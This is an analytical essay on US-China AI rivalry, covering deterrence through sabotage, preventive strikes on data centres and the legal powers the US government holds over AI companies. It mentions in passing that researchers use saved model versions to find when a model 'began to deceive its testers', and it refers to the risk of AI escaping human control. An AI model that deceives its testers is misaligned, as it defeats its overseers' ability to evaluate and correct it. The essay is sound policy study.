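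China would first have to believe that the United States could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks a small lead could grow quickly once AI did the research, since chips and algorithms still have much room to improve. Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that such a lead would be decisive. A country can keep its launch systems off any network hackers could reach. Even a swarm of tiny drones sent to jam its missile launchers would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads.

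Chinese leaders would also have to expect the United States to use its advantage against them. Delaney asks about near-total disempowerment, in which the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. The United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments it saw as threats. But even a dominant United States would lose trade with China in a confrontation, and it might lose some cities if any Chinese missiles survived.

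China would then have to notice in time. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American AI closely, and thinks a transition lasting months or years would give Beijing time to respond. In a much slower transition, the United States might never get far enough ahead to dominate. But even if Chinese officials knew exactly what an American company was doing, they could still misjudge where it would lead. Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

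Finally, China would have to act. It might hold back because it feared retaliation or expected to catch up by copying American models.

Delaney assigns a single probability of about 70% to the first three beliefs. He then estimates the chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and the chance that the United States would back down.

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Running total |
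|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment | 70% | 70% |
| Chinese attacks delay US AI by six months or more | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

Delaney's estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM would restrain the United States (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252). They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down (0.42 × 0.4), which is the outcome most likely to lead to war.

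### When the steps are correlated

Delaney says he is treating the three steps as largely independent, though he doesn't strictly need to. If 60% is the chance of an attack *given* that China already expects disempowerment, that figure already includes any link between the two. But people find it hard to estimate conditional probabilities. They tend to consider each step on its own and then multiply, which can give a badly wrong answer if the steps have a common cause.

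Suppose there is an even chance that some event, such as a huge cyberattack by an AI system, convinces everyone that AI is dangerous. The three steps have probabilities of 95%, 85% and 80% if it happens, and 45%, 35% and 40% if it doesn't. These invented figures average to Delaney's 70%, 60% and 60%. But the chance of all three steps is 65% if the event happens and 6% if it doesn't, which averages to 35%, rather than the 25% obtained by multiplying Delaney's figures.

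Correlation can also lower the total. An event that convinced Beijing that superintelligence was decisive might also convince Washington, making it less willing to back down. If the last step has a probability of 40% in the alarmed world and 80% in the calm one, the total falls to 22%.

The number of steps also affects the final estimate. Someone who split Delaney's first step into its three beliefs and gave each a generous-sounding 80% would get 51% for that step instead of 70%. The final estimate would drop to 18% without any new evidence about China.

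Two readers of the essay disagreed with it in opposite directions. One gave the steps probabilities of 90%, 95% and 70%, at least for milder kinds of sabotage. These multiply to about 60%, but the reader called them "very highly correlated". The other doubted the first step, arguing that China's leaders are mostly older officials who rose through the party and would find the idea that superintelligence will end their rule outlandish. The heads of Chinese technology companies could also keep assuring them that China was only slightly behind. Such leaders might watch for the danger without being sure enough of it to risk a war.

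The first reader also pointed out that China does not need to believe in a decisive advantage to hack an American AI company, because wanting to keep up is reason enough. Delaney's chain leaves this out, so it is a better guide to missile strikes than to cyberattacks. Even if the chain's first step is unlikely, alignment researchers could still face quiet tampering.

### What Washington seems to believe

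American officials clearly think AI matters for national security, and some expect serious danger soon. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months, not years, away. But an AI could cripple a government's computers without being superintelligent or giving its owner lasting dominance.

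The fullest recent account of what Washington might fear from Chinese AI comes from Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, sorts the risks into three domains:

- **Kinetic** risks involve physical force and cyberattacks, such as Chinese officers using AI to plan operations.
- **Cognitive** risks involve information, including surveillance, censorship and propaganda.
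- **Economic-technological** risks involve Chinese dominance of industries and other countries' dependence on Chinese models.

In each domain, the Chinese state might use AI directly or benefit as Chinese models spread abroad. Remler mostly leaves the risk of AI escaping human control to other researchers, except where weak Chinese safeguards make that risk worse.

Remler mainly argues that Washington should worry about what Chinese AI can do, not how far behind it is. A Chinese model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better. Delaney, by contrast, reasons that the size of the gap decides whether anyone has cause to panic. Remler may be right about cyberattacks, but his approach doesn't help much with the fear of a decisive advantage, which is by definition about relative power.

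His approach could still be useful for alignment, even though he scorns those who want to work with Beijing on AI safety. He wants the government to measure whether Chinese models have crossed specific capability thresholds. Negotiators would need similar measurements to agree on a capability ceiling.

Budgets are a useful check on official statements, because spending money is harder than giving a warning. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for evaluations of advanced Chinese models. By June 2026, Remler found, the Commerce Department had published three, each weeks or months late. He asks Congress to give the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at least $10–20 million a year for this work. By comparison, American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Caixin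 Global (2026). Intelligence agencies may be spending far more in secret. But the public record looks like that of a government that wants to win an important industrial and military competition but doesn't expect it to end soon with a single winner.

### What Beijing seems to believe

Xi Jinping has called technology "the main arena of international competition". Remler reports that China's 15th Five-Year Plan puts AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy. The plan also includes AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through government and the economy. The programme's first two priorities are faster scientific discovery and new ways of doing research and development. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi said China must use AI to speed up breakthroughs "in every field".

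These are ambitious aims, and AI that speeds up every field would speed up AI research too. But they describe a technology that China wants to use widely, not a race whose loser can never recover. Official worries about safety also go beyond alignment. The 2025 version of China's AI safety framework lists challenges to the existing social order among its risks. Remler, who wants tougher American policies, concludes that Chinese AI governance is really a means of political control. He may be too quick to dismiss Chinese concern about other dangers, but the rules he describes do make the party's authority central.

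Some Chinese companies have more radical goals. Remler writes that DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, presents the company as a research lab devoted to artificial general intelligence, and that Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.AI) have a similar vision. In March 2026, MiniMax estimated that its M2.7 model had handled 30–50% of the work of its own development. If officials learn about superintelligence from these companies, their views could change quickly. Or the companies could reassure them that China is keeping up, as Delaney's sceptical reader suggested.

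Beijing's complaints about the United States come closer to a fear of dominance. In September the commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). But the ministry was complaining about chips, data and market access, and a government can hold that grievance for decades without seeing a reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry instead about a monopoly on decisive weapons.

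This evidence doesn't settle what either government believes in private. Officials might hide their fear of superintelligence to avoid alarming a rival, or exaggerate it to get a bigger budget. On the public evidence, though, Delaney's 70% looks high for Beijing today. He partly allows for this, because he expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI improves.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Until July 2026, American officials relied on estimates that China was six to 12 months behind in AI, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat every American model in a ranking of front-end coding, which produces what users see on a website.

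In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind US models in performance. The gap had been about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months, or about one generation of models.

Other measurements show a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. In May CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 to be about eight months behind. Developers could not have seen two of CAISI's tests in advance. This matters because a company can raise its score on a public test by training on similar material.

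A small difference in average scores can hide large differences in particular skills. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some American models scored close to 90%. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), American and British government testers also found it well behind the best models at cyberattacks. A general deciding whether to fear a rival's AI would care more about those results than about how well it builds websites.

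Months are also an imperfect unit, because the pace of AI progress changes. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind, fewer than before, but added that "the months are denser now". If AI is improving at 1.4 times its historical rate, which is METR's broader estimate, a six-month gap contains as much progress as more than eight months used to.

The gap may now be growing again. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but may not do so until 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Washington's November chip restrictions limit Moonshot's access to computing power abroad, and the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions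 are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as long as nine months.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, and a company that reached recursive self-improvement might keep its best models entirely to itself. A rival could then believe it was two months behind when it was much further behind.

### The dispute over copying

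Part of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is far cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security.

In an advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency officially accused the three companies that Anthropic had named, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models. The agencies said that "industrial-scale" distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and not merely a supplement, CyberScoop reported. The advisory also listed which American models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to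 The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charges were groundless. It called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. According to Xinhua, the ministry also said it was willing to discuss AI risks in the planned talks between the two governments.

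The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it is not illegal, but neither point addresses the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Washington's claim that copying is the core of Chinese strategy is harder to judge. It has some support from the delay to GLM-5.5, which one person familiar with the matter blamed partly on better safeguards against distillation. But Chinese companies also train very large models of their own, and the new limits on chips are slowing them too.

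If China stays close mainly by copying, American officials can hope to widen their lead by blocking the copying, and they have less reason to negotiate a limit. Chinese officials should find the same possibility worrying. A company can distil a model only if it can query it, so if an American developer kept its models private during recursion, China would lose its cheapest way of catching up just when falling behind became most dangerous.

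### What a narrow gap means for alignment research

A narrow gap between American and Chinese AI makes sudden dominance less likely. Delaney points out that nothing special happens if the United States reaches superintelligence a week before China. If Chinese models stay nearly as good as American ones, China probably keeps its independence and has little reason to attack. Alignment researchers could then work with less fear of sabotage and less pressure to keep their work secret.

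But the leading project also has less time to be careful. At the invented baseline of 5,000 useful hours of alignment work a month, a project with an eight-month lead could do 40,000 hours before a rival caught up, while one with a lead of two and a half months could do 12,500.

A narrow gap is also less reassuring for Beijing if AI progress speeds up. If recursion fitted ten years of progress into one, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, a country that started recursion two and a half months before its rival would be about 25 months ahead, at today's pace, when the rival began. The rival might then be unable to keep up. Remler cites an Institute for Progress estimate that, without exports of advanced chips to China, the United States has more than ten times as much computing power. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could then run ten times as many copies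 to do AI research.

The same gap of a few months can look safe or alarming, depending on whether a government expects recursive self-improvement. Chinese leaders who doubt it will happen can be relaxed about being that far behind. American leaders who expect it might see those months as their only chance to win, and refuse to spend any of them on alignment. This combination would be bad for alignment research, because Washington would be in a hurry and Beijing would see no reason to threaten it or offer a deal that could slow it down.

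## How much delay an attack would cause, and whether it would start a war

Leaders alarmed by a rival's AI would still have to consider what an attack could achieve. No state is known to have attacked an AI project to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes and from the Iranian drones that hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026.

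### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel claimed to have set back Iraq's nuclear ambitions by at least ten years, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the attack, and that the attack led it to start one in secret. Losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but within a decade it was close to being able to build a bomb. Inspectors discovered how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991.

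Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 of the machines. Some American officials estimated that the attack delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher who examined international inspectors' data, thought the effect was much smaller and that the attack might have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its plant. Iran replaced the broken machines within months at a site the inspectors were visiting, which shows that it did not need to rebuild in secret.

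In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the main ones. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a delay of only a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years. Much of the dispute was about what had survived. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the bombing, and inspectors could not confirm afterwards where it was. Iran also suspended cooperation with the inspectors, so outsiders had little way to tell whether it was rebuilding in secret.

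The United States and Israel began a second war with Iran on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first American strikes, and attacked nuclear sites again. As a result, nobody will learn how long Iran would have needed to recover from the first attacks. The delay from the second attacks also depends mainly on how much material and expertise survived.

Syria does not seem to have ever replaced the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, but it had relied on foreign help to build the reactor and soon fell into civil war. The United States and China could rebuild far more easily than any of these countries. Also, if officials with spies and satellites cannot agree after an attack whether they have gained three months or two years, they can hardly promise a president a particular delay before attacking either country's AI industry.

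### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon confirmed that on 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, drones "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing division, and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain (AFP, *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war*, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that rent out computing power on an enormous scale (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

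Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones so that a fault in one will not disable the others. The drones knocked out two. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and water from the fire suppression systems damaged some of the equipment. Amazon immediately warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

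Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore the resources and data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that the Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Cheap drones had disabled expensive data centers for at least six months, but most customers had resumed their work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. Amazon was also planning to spend $220 billion during the year, mostly on new infrastructure.

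Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, and Iran and the US were already at war, so this was not preventive sabotage. The strikes therefore give good evidence about physical damage but almost none about whether a peacetime attack on a data centre would start a war. They may still make attacking data centres a more familiar idea to military planners. Analysts quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, saw a new kind of warfare in which AI's strategic importance makes data centres worth attacking.

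### Why AI would be harder to set back than uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for deterrence partly on how easily AI projects can be sabotaged. The Amazon strikes support this claim, but only for the buildings. An AI company can keep copies of its model weights in several countries, and its researchers will still remember the algorithms after an attack. A nuclear programme, by contrast, needs enriched uranium, which takes months or years to make and cannot be copied.

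An attack would cause delay mainly by destroying chips. A rough estimate is:

months of delay = share of research computing lost × months needed to replace it

If a company lost half its research computing for a year, it would fall about six months behind. Oscar Delaney used a six-month delay as his test of an effective Chinese attack. To cause that delay, China would have to hit enough sites to remove half of a company's research chips and then keep the company from replacing them for a year. If the company made up half of the loss by diverting chips from its customers to research, the delay would shrink to three months.

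Better algorithms would help the victim further. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a company with half its chips left could match its earlier performance after eight months. It would still be behind where it would have been without the attack, but the attacker would have to attack again to keep it below a fixed level of capability.

There are two reasons to expect longer delays. Recursion might need more computing power in one place than a company could quickly assemble elsewhere. And an attack on a chip factory would do more lasting harm than one on a data centre, because so few factories make the best chips. Such an attack would also hurt every country that buys those chips. In a series of role-playing games about the AI race, disruptions to chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made relations between the players less stable.

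Rebuilding in secret would be harder than it was for Iraq, because large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. A government could still divide the work among smaller sites or put some of them underground. The UAE was considering underground data centres after the Amazon strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A government that had just lost several buildings above ground might be willing to pay for the extra cooling that underground sites need.

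### When an attack starts to look worthwhile

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would lose 100 units if a rival succeeded. An attack would reduce the rival's chance of success by a third, but it has a 20% risk of starting a war in which the government would lose 80 units. The expected loss from war is therefore 16 units, whatever the rival's chance of success.

| Rival's chance of success | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost of war | Net gain from attacking |
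|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| 48% | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 16 | 4 |

The attack becomes attractive once the rival's chance of success rises above 48%, so a project that seems close to success is in the most danger. A government could also attack because of a mistaken intelligence estimate. If it believed the chance was 60% when it was really 30%, it would expect to gain 4 units by attacking but would lose 6.

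The result is also sensitive to the other numbers. If the rival had good backups and an attack reduced its chance of success by only a tenth, the attack would prevent at most 10 units of harm and would never be worth the risk of war. An attack would also never be worth the risk if the war might be nuclear and would do 800 units of harm. But if leaders believed that a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence, they might put the harm from its success at 1,000 rather than 100, and the threshold would fall from 48% to under 5%.

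The example treats the attack as a single event, but the attacks on Iran suggest that a government may need to attack more than once. If each attack caused a year of delay and had a 20% risk of starting a war, a government that wanted three years of delay would face a 49% risk of at least one war. Later attacks might be riskier, because the victim would have had time to prepare a response.

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out a general framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive war. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, uses such a framework to examine three scenarios. It finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

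The invented example illustrates one possible reason for the second finding. A country that already had AGI might expect to fight a war more effectively and suffer less in it. If the harm from war fell from 80 to 30, the expected harm would be 6, and attacking would be attractive if the rival had more than an 18% chance of success. A country that was behind would have to attack an opponent whose weapons might be improving every month.

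According to a passage from the RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be rapid and the first country's lead will last. Telling officials more about superintelligence might therefore make them more careful about losing control of it, but also more willing to bomb another country's AI project.

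CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published by Jacob Stokes in August 2026, urges US agencies to study how they might stop China from reaching AGI first. The options range from diplomacy and espionage to military strikes on data centres, perhaps before China has finished its system. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* notes. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that it would be reckless to strike data centres over what China might later do with them.

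Stokes wants officials to work out in advance what intelligence would justify an attack, which is sensible if the alternative is improvising in a crisis. But in the example, officials would need intelligence precise enough to distinguish a 40% chance of success from a 60% one, and experts cannot even agree on how many months behind China is.

### Why both countries might choose sabotage

In the analysis so far, the rival could respond only by going to war. In Root's model, which RAND published in June 2026, both the United States and China choose how to act. The simplest version is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly although both would gain from cooperating. Mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other.

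The following invented payoffs have the same structure. The first number in each cell goes to the United States and the second to China.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **US sabotages** | 10, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 10 from sabotage and 8 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 3 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. Sabotage is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 3 each when they could have cooperated and got 8 each.

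Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. He finds that each makes competition and instability worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate by giving them a reason to behave well towards an opponent they may meet again.

The invented payoffs show how a wonder weapon could weaken that reason. Suppose each country cooperates until the other cheats, and then sabotages forever. With the payoffs above, cooperation can last if each round has at least a 29% chance of being followed by another. If a breakthrough raises the reward for cheating from 10 to 30, that chance has to be at least 81%. A country that expects the next breakthrough to settle the contest will not believe the chance of another round on the same terms is close to 81%.

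Shared dangers can give rivals a reason to cooperate. Suppose any sabotage leads both countries to rush and take risks with misaligned AI, lowering each country's expected payoff by 5. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 5, less than the 8 from mutual cooperation. But if the rival is going to sabotage anyway, a country gets −2 by sabotaging too and −4 by cooperating. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both countries cooperate and one in which both sabotage. Each country would cooperate if it trusted the other to do so.

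Craig Martin and Michael Kelly are more optimistic, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This need not contradict Root, who also thinks shared risks could make cooperation possible. Game theory cannot determine how large those risks are. If officials in both capitals doubt that AI could escape control, they will play something closer to the first game, even if the second describes their situation better.

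### How players behave in exercises

Exercises give some idea of how people act with little time and poor information. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants discuss a national security crisis with someone playing the US national security advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, participants who saw a large advantage in reaching AGI first wanted a more aggressive response. This agrees with the RAND study of preventive attack, although neither can show what a real president would do.

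In a board game about the AI race, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). According to the RAND study, an attack is more likely to come from a state protecting its monopoly. The game may have differed because players can start a war without anyone dying and have little reason to accept a slow defeat. But a desperate government might also see little reason to accept a slow defeat, and the leader cannot know beforehand whether its rival is desperate.

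Even a country that meant to avoid war could provoke one. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Michael Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped to organise with American and Chinese teams. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Beijing could similarly mistake stronger defences around American data centres for preparations for recursion.

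In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could improve stability, since governments may miscalculate while they are still guessing what AGI will do. If this uncertain period carries a 1% risk of war each month, shortening it from 24 months to 12 would reduce the total risk from about 21% to 11%. But it might also halve the time available for AI-assisted alignment research. If that research reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than about one percentage point a month, the slower course is safer overall, assuming a war and an AI disaster would be equally bad.

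### What an attack would do to alignment research

An attack would give alignment researchers more time but fewer chips. The invented baseline project gives 10% of its AI labour to alignment and does 60,000 useful hours in the 12 months before dangerous AI arrives. In this example, an attack now destroys half the project's computing power, which takes six months to replace, and dangerous AI arrives after a fixed amount of capability research, however long that takes.

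| Alignment's share while the company rebuilds | Months until dangerous AI | Useful alignment hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.8 | 51,700 |
| 10% | 15.0 | 60,000 |
| 20% | 15.3 | 76,700 |

If alignment research keeps a 10% share of the company's computing power, the attack delays dangerous AI by three months but adds no useful hours of alignment research. The total rises only if the company gives alignment a larger share while it recovers. A company that has just lost half its computers may reduce that share instead, because it will want to catch up with competitors and keep its paying customers. Other businesses that lost computing power in the attack would also be trying to rent whatever was left.

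The delay would help human researchers more than AI systems, because people can spend the three extra months studying existing results or working on conceptual problems that need few chips. An attack is therefore less damaging if human insight is what alignment research mainly lacks. For someone who expects AI systems to do most of the research, an agreed pause is much better than an attack because it leaves the computers running.

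An attack might destroy data that matters more to alignment researchers than to anyone else. A company will probably keep several copies of its best model, but it may be less careful with old experiment records and versions of the model saved during training. Researchers can use those earlier versions to find out when a model began to deceive its testers. If the only copies of this data were in one building, a strike could destroy evidence that would be expensive or impossible to recreate, even if the company's product kept running from a backup.

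The attacking country keeps its own computers if the victim doesn't retaliate. If an American attack delayed Chinese AI by six months, an American project could spend those months on alignment without losing its lead, which would add 30,000 useful hours at 5,000 a month. But the project would have to delay its own dangerous systems for those six months, and a government frightened enough to bomb a nuclear power's data centres might not allow that. It would expect China to rebuild and would want American AI to be much stronger by then.

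## What US law allows the government to take or direct

If the US government feared losing the AI race and wanted control of the leading companies, it would have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as rationing copper or protecting military equipment from spies. It could not simply order the companies to hand themselves over. Most of these laws let officials stop a company from doing something, but far fewer let them make it do something new, which limits how far the government could redirect AI research labour without the company's consent.

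### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act (DPA) comes closest to letting the government command companies. Under Title I, an agency can place a "rated" order that a company must fill before its other work. The regulation in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* requires companies to accept rated orders, with some exceptions, and forbids them to charge more than for comparable ordinary orders. If chips were short, an AI company would have to run the Pentagon's rated orders first.

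Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the president need only deem an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) also lists two required findings: that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. But the statute requires these findings for controls on a material's general distribution in the marketplace, so the government could argue that an order to one AI company doesn't need them.

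A company has a limited number of working days to accept or reject a rated order, and less time in an emergency. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would probably take the prison term seriously. The DPA also protects a company that complies from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

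### Reserving computing power

Title I also lets the president decide who gets a company's materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what terms, if he thinks national defence requires it. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration metals between military and civilian producers. The current regulations allow the Commerce Department to make a company set capacity aside for defence orders, limit how much it devotes to a given use, or stop an activity. Commerce must first conclude that priority orders would not meet the need or would badly disrupt the economy. eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires the company to comply, with few exceptions.

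This is probably the government's best legal route to AI research labour, because cloud companies already sell computing power as a service. If the government set aside 40% of the research computing in the invented baseline project, and alignment kept its 10% share of the rest, the year's useful alignment hours would fall from 60,000 to 36,000. An order more favourable to alignment could limit the chips used to train stronger models without restricting alignment research. The DPA's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which would give government lawyers an argument for such an order.

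James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so the government would have few precedents for using it.

### Retraining a model or handing over its weights

The law is much less clear when the government wants something a company doesn't already sell. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, treats this as the main question about the Pentagon's threat in February to use the DPA against Anthropic. He separates two demands the Pentagon might have made.

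The milder demand was for Claude without the contract terms that prohibited its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government could say that this was the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its service and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, but that the broad wording of the allocation power strengthens the government's case.

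The more extreme demand was for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the regulations normally let a company reject a rated order for something it does not supply. Commerce can override that rule, and some agencies believe the DPA lets them compel companies to make new products. Baker thinks that power would require clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine supports his view, since it tells judges to be sceptical when officials claim a vast power based on ambiguous wording. The government's best counterargument is that the DPA defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item.

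Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The government would have a better case under the DPA, which does grant the power to compel, but a judge might still refuse to make a company build something that contradicts its own product.

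Under the same test, the government would probably struggle to obtain model weights. Leading American companies mostly sell the use of their models and keep the weights, so an order for a copy would probably count as an order for a new product. A company that already installed its model on customers' own machines would have a weaker objection. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, which might have allowed the government to take the weights, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. A commercial chatbot is unlikely to qualify.

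A company might give in before a court answered any of these questions. If it fought, Rozenshtein expects it would comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days.

### The DPA's expiry date

As of 5 December 2026, the main powers of the Defense Production Act (DPA) are due to expire on 11 December. Congress moved the date from 30 September in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that another stopgap is the most likely outcome, perhaps lasting until February or March. A spending bill extends the DPA only if Congress includes an extension in it, as it did last time.

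If the DPA lapsed, agencies could not issue new rated contracts. They could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had a priority rating, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress let the act lapse for about ten months in 1990–91 and again in the autumn of 2025, and revived it both times. A lapse could therefore give an AI company some time, but the company could not count on it lasting long.

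A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the law to September 2031 and let the president use priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The emergency requirement would be easy to meet, because a president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation.

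### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. These restrictions can take effect the same day, but they cover only property in which a foreign country or national has some interest.

Courts have read "interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because the money was meant to benefit people overseas. AI companies have foreign investors, customers and suppliers, so a president could use IEEPA to block an investment or a data centre deal. IEEPA would be poorly suited to directing research inside an American company. The president can confiscate property under it only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners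 involved in the hostilities or attack.

IEEPA also exempts the import and export of "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on this exemption to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Nobody knows whether model weights would qualify. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of the tariffs Trump had imposed under IEEPA, so judges may be wary of another novel use of the law.

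### Export controls

Export controls work faster than the DPA and require no emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad. It can skip the usual public rulemaking by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately.

The deemed-export rule also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If Commerce put a model's weights under export controls, an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco could not see them without a licence. The rule exempts permanent residents.

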